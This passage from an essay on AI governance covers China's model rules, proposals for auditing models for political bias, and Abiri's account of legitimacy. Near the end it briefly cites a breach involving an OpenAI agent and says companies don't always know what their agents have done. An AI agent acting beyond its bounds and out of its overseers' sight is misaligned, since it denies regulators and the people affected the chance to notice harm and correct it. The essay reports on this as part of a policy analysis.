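China is an awkward example for the governance view because its regulator already has three of the four powers the view asks for: it sets limits on what models may say, makes developers test for compliance, and can keep unapproved models out of the country. In some respects it has used these powers more fully than the EU has. It lacks the fourth power, which is to represent the people affected. They can hardly use these models to criticise the rules if the models must refuse to criticise the Party. A defender of the governance view can fairly say that it was always about who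 may contest a system's aims as well as who sets them. But then "more governance" is too vague a recommendation, since a country could strengthen inspection and enforcement for years without giving its citizens more say.

Ball and Hackemann discuss two replies to their warning. The first is that censors don't need alignment methods because they can ban foreign models, as China has. This reply is fairly weak, since a ban deprives a country of a useful technology, whereas steering a model lets the government keep the technology and control its output. The second is that courts and constitutions prevent such abuse in liberal democracies. They can do so only where governments respect the courts, and in the United States the Constitution may even protect a private owner's right to slant a model.

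Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because unsafe models also do serious harm. They want independent auditors to see how developers train their models, and they want researchers to build tests that can detect political bias and missing information without the developer's help. They also want people to have several competing models to choose from. Competition would work well for a Grok user, who can switch to another model, but poorly for someone whose government approves every model on sale. The tests would be useful in both cases, because people outside a country could use them to find out what its models leave out.

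### Legitimacy as a separate aim

A well-meaning government might set good rules for AI that people refuse to accept. Abiri therefore argues that regulators should treat legitimacy as a separate aim from alignment. In his sense, an authority is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it exercises its power rightfully. An AI system can be aligned, meaning that it pursues good objectives and behaves safely, even if people don't accept that whoever chose those objectives had the right to do so.

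Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms gave far more people access to an audience and made it easier to organise, but many of the same people came to resent that a handful of companies decided what everyone could see and say. The companies responded with written rules, appeals, and in Meta's case an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about content and publishes its reasons, much like a court. Abiri thinks such a board can make people more willing to accept how Meta moderates content, but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

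The example doesn't separate the two aims as cleanly as he suggests. Critics also accused the platforms of spreading falsehoods and making people more polarised, so users may have been angry about what the systems did as well as who controlled them. A clearer case would be a system whose results nearly everyone liked but whose authority they still rejected. The bank might be one if its managers set the single price of £290 on their own, because borrowers who liked the price might still object that the managers could change it again.

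Abiri proposes that people make the rules through institutions they already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures and public agencies. He also wants companies to explain the rules in familiar terms, and anyone affected by a decision to be able to get an impartial review of it. He suggests, for instance, that a model's constitution could be adopted and amended through a public process. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly argues for using existing law as a target for AI systems, partly because legitimate institutions develop it through processes that aim to be open and accountable. But existing law often has no rule for the case at hand. If no law in the bank's country forbids it to charge people more for not knowing the market, an assistant that follows the law can keep doing so.

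Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people believe, and people can be wrong. Abiri cites a study in which respondents in China considered policies more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship and no independent court could review it. Signs of fair treatment, such as being allowed to speak, had a larger effect. The standard in the fair-process view is whether people could accept the principles as fairly chosen, not whether they do. The 30 borrowers who pay £500 may regard the bank as legitimate as long as they don't know what the other 70 pay, so a regulator that aimed only for acceptance would have a reason not to tell them.

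### Whether weak institutions count against the view

On this evidence, institutions in late 2026 were doing only a small part of what the governance view requires. This doesn't directly show that we badly need better institutions, as the view's defenders may say, or that the view is unrealistic, as its critics may say. If alignment is a question of who sets, checks and contests a system's aims, it remains one even when those responsible do this badly, just as crime remains a matter for the police in a town where they solve few cases.

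Weak institutions do matter when deciding what to do next. Someone who expects very dangerous AI within two years, but expects new regulators to take five years, has a good reason to fund technical work first. This argument is about timing, and someone who thinks governance is the deeper problem could also make it.

The claim that institutional weakness shows a need for stronger institutions must also be testable. If every success of regulation supports the governance view and every failure shows that we need more regulation, no evidence could count against it. A case where an institution had the relevant power, used it properly, and achieved nothing would be evidence against the view's practical advice. The Medicare breach isn't such a case, because Australia had no AI regulator and no rule requiring OpenAI to report incidents. The EU comes closer, because it does require reports and the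 Commission still read about some incidents in the newspapers. Virkkunen's explanation, that companies don't always know what their agents have done, suggests that a reporting law can't work well until engineers can monitor those agents.

A fair assessment would also compare public institutions with the alternative, not only with an ideal. Without them, the companies that build AI would make most of the decisions about it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI decided how closely to watch its agent, how long to spend checking the facts, and which address in Canberra to write to. The Australian government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened.
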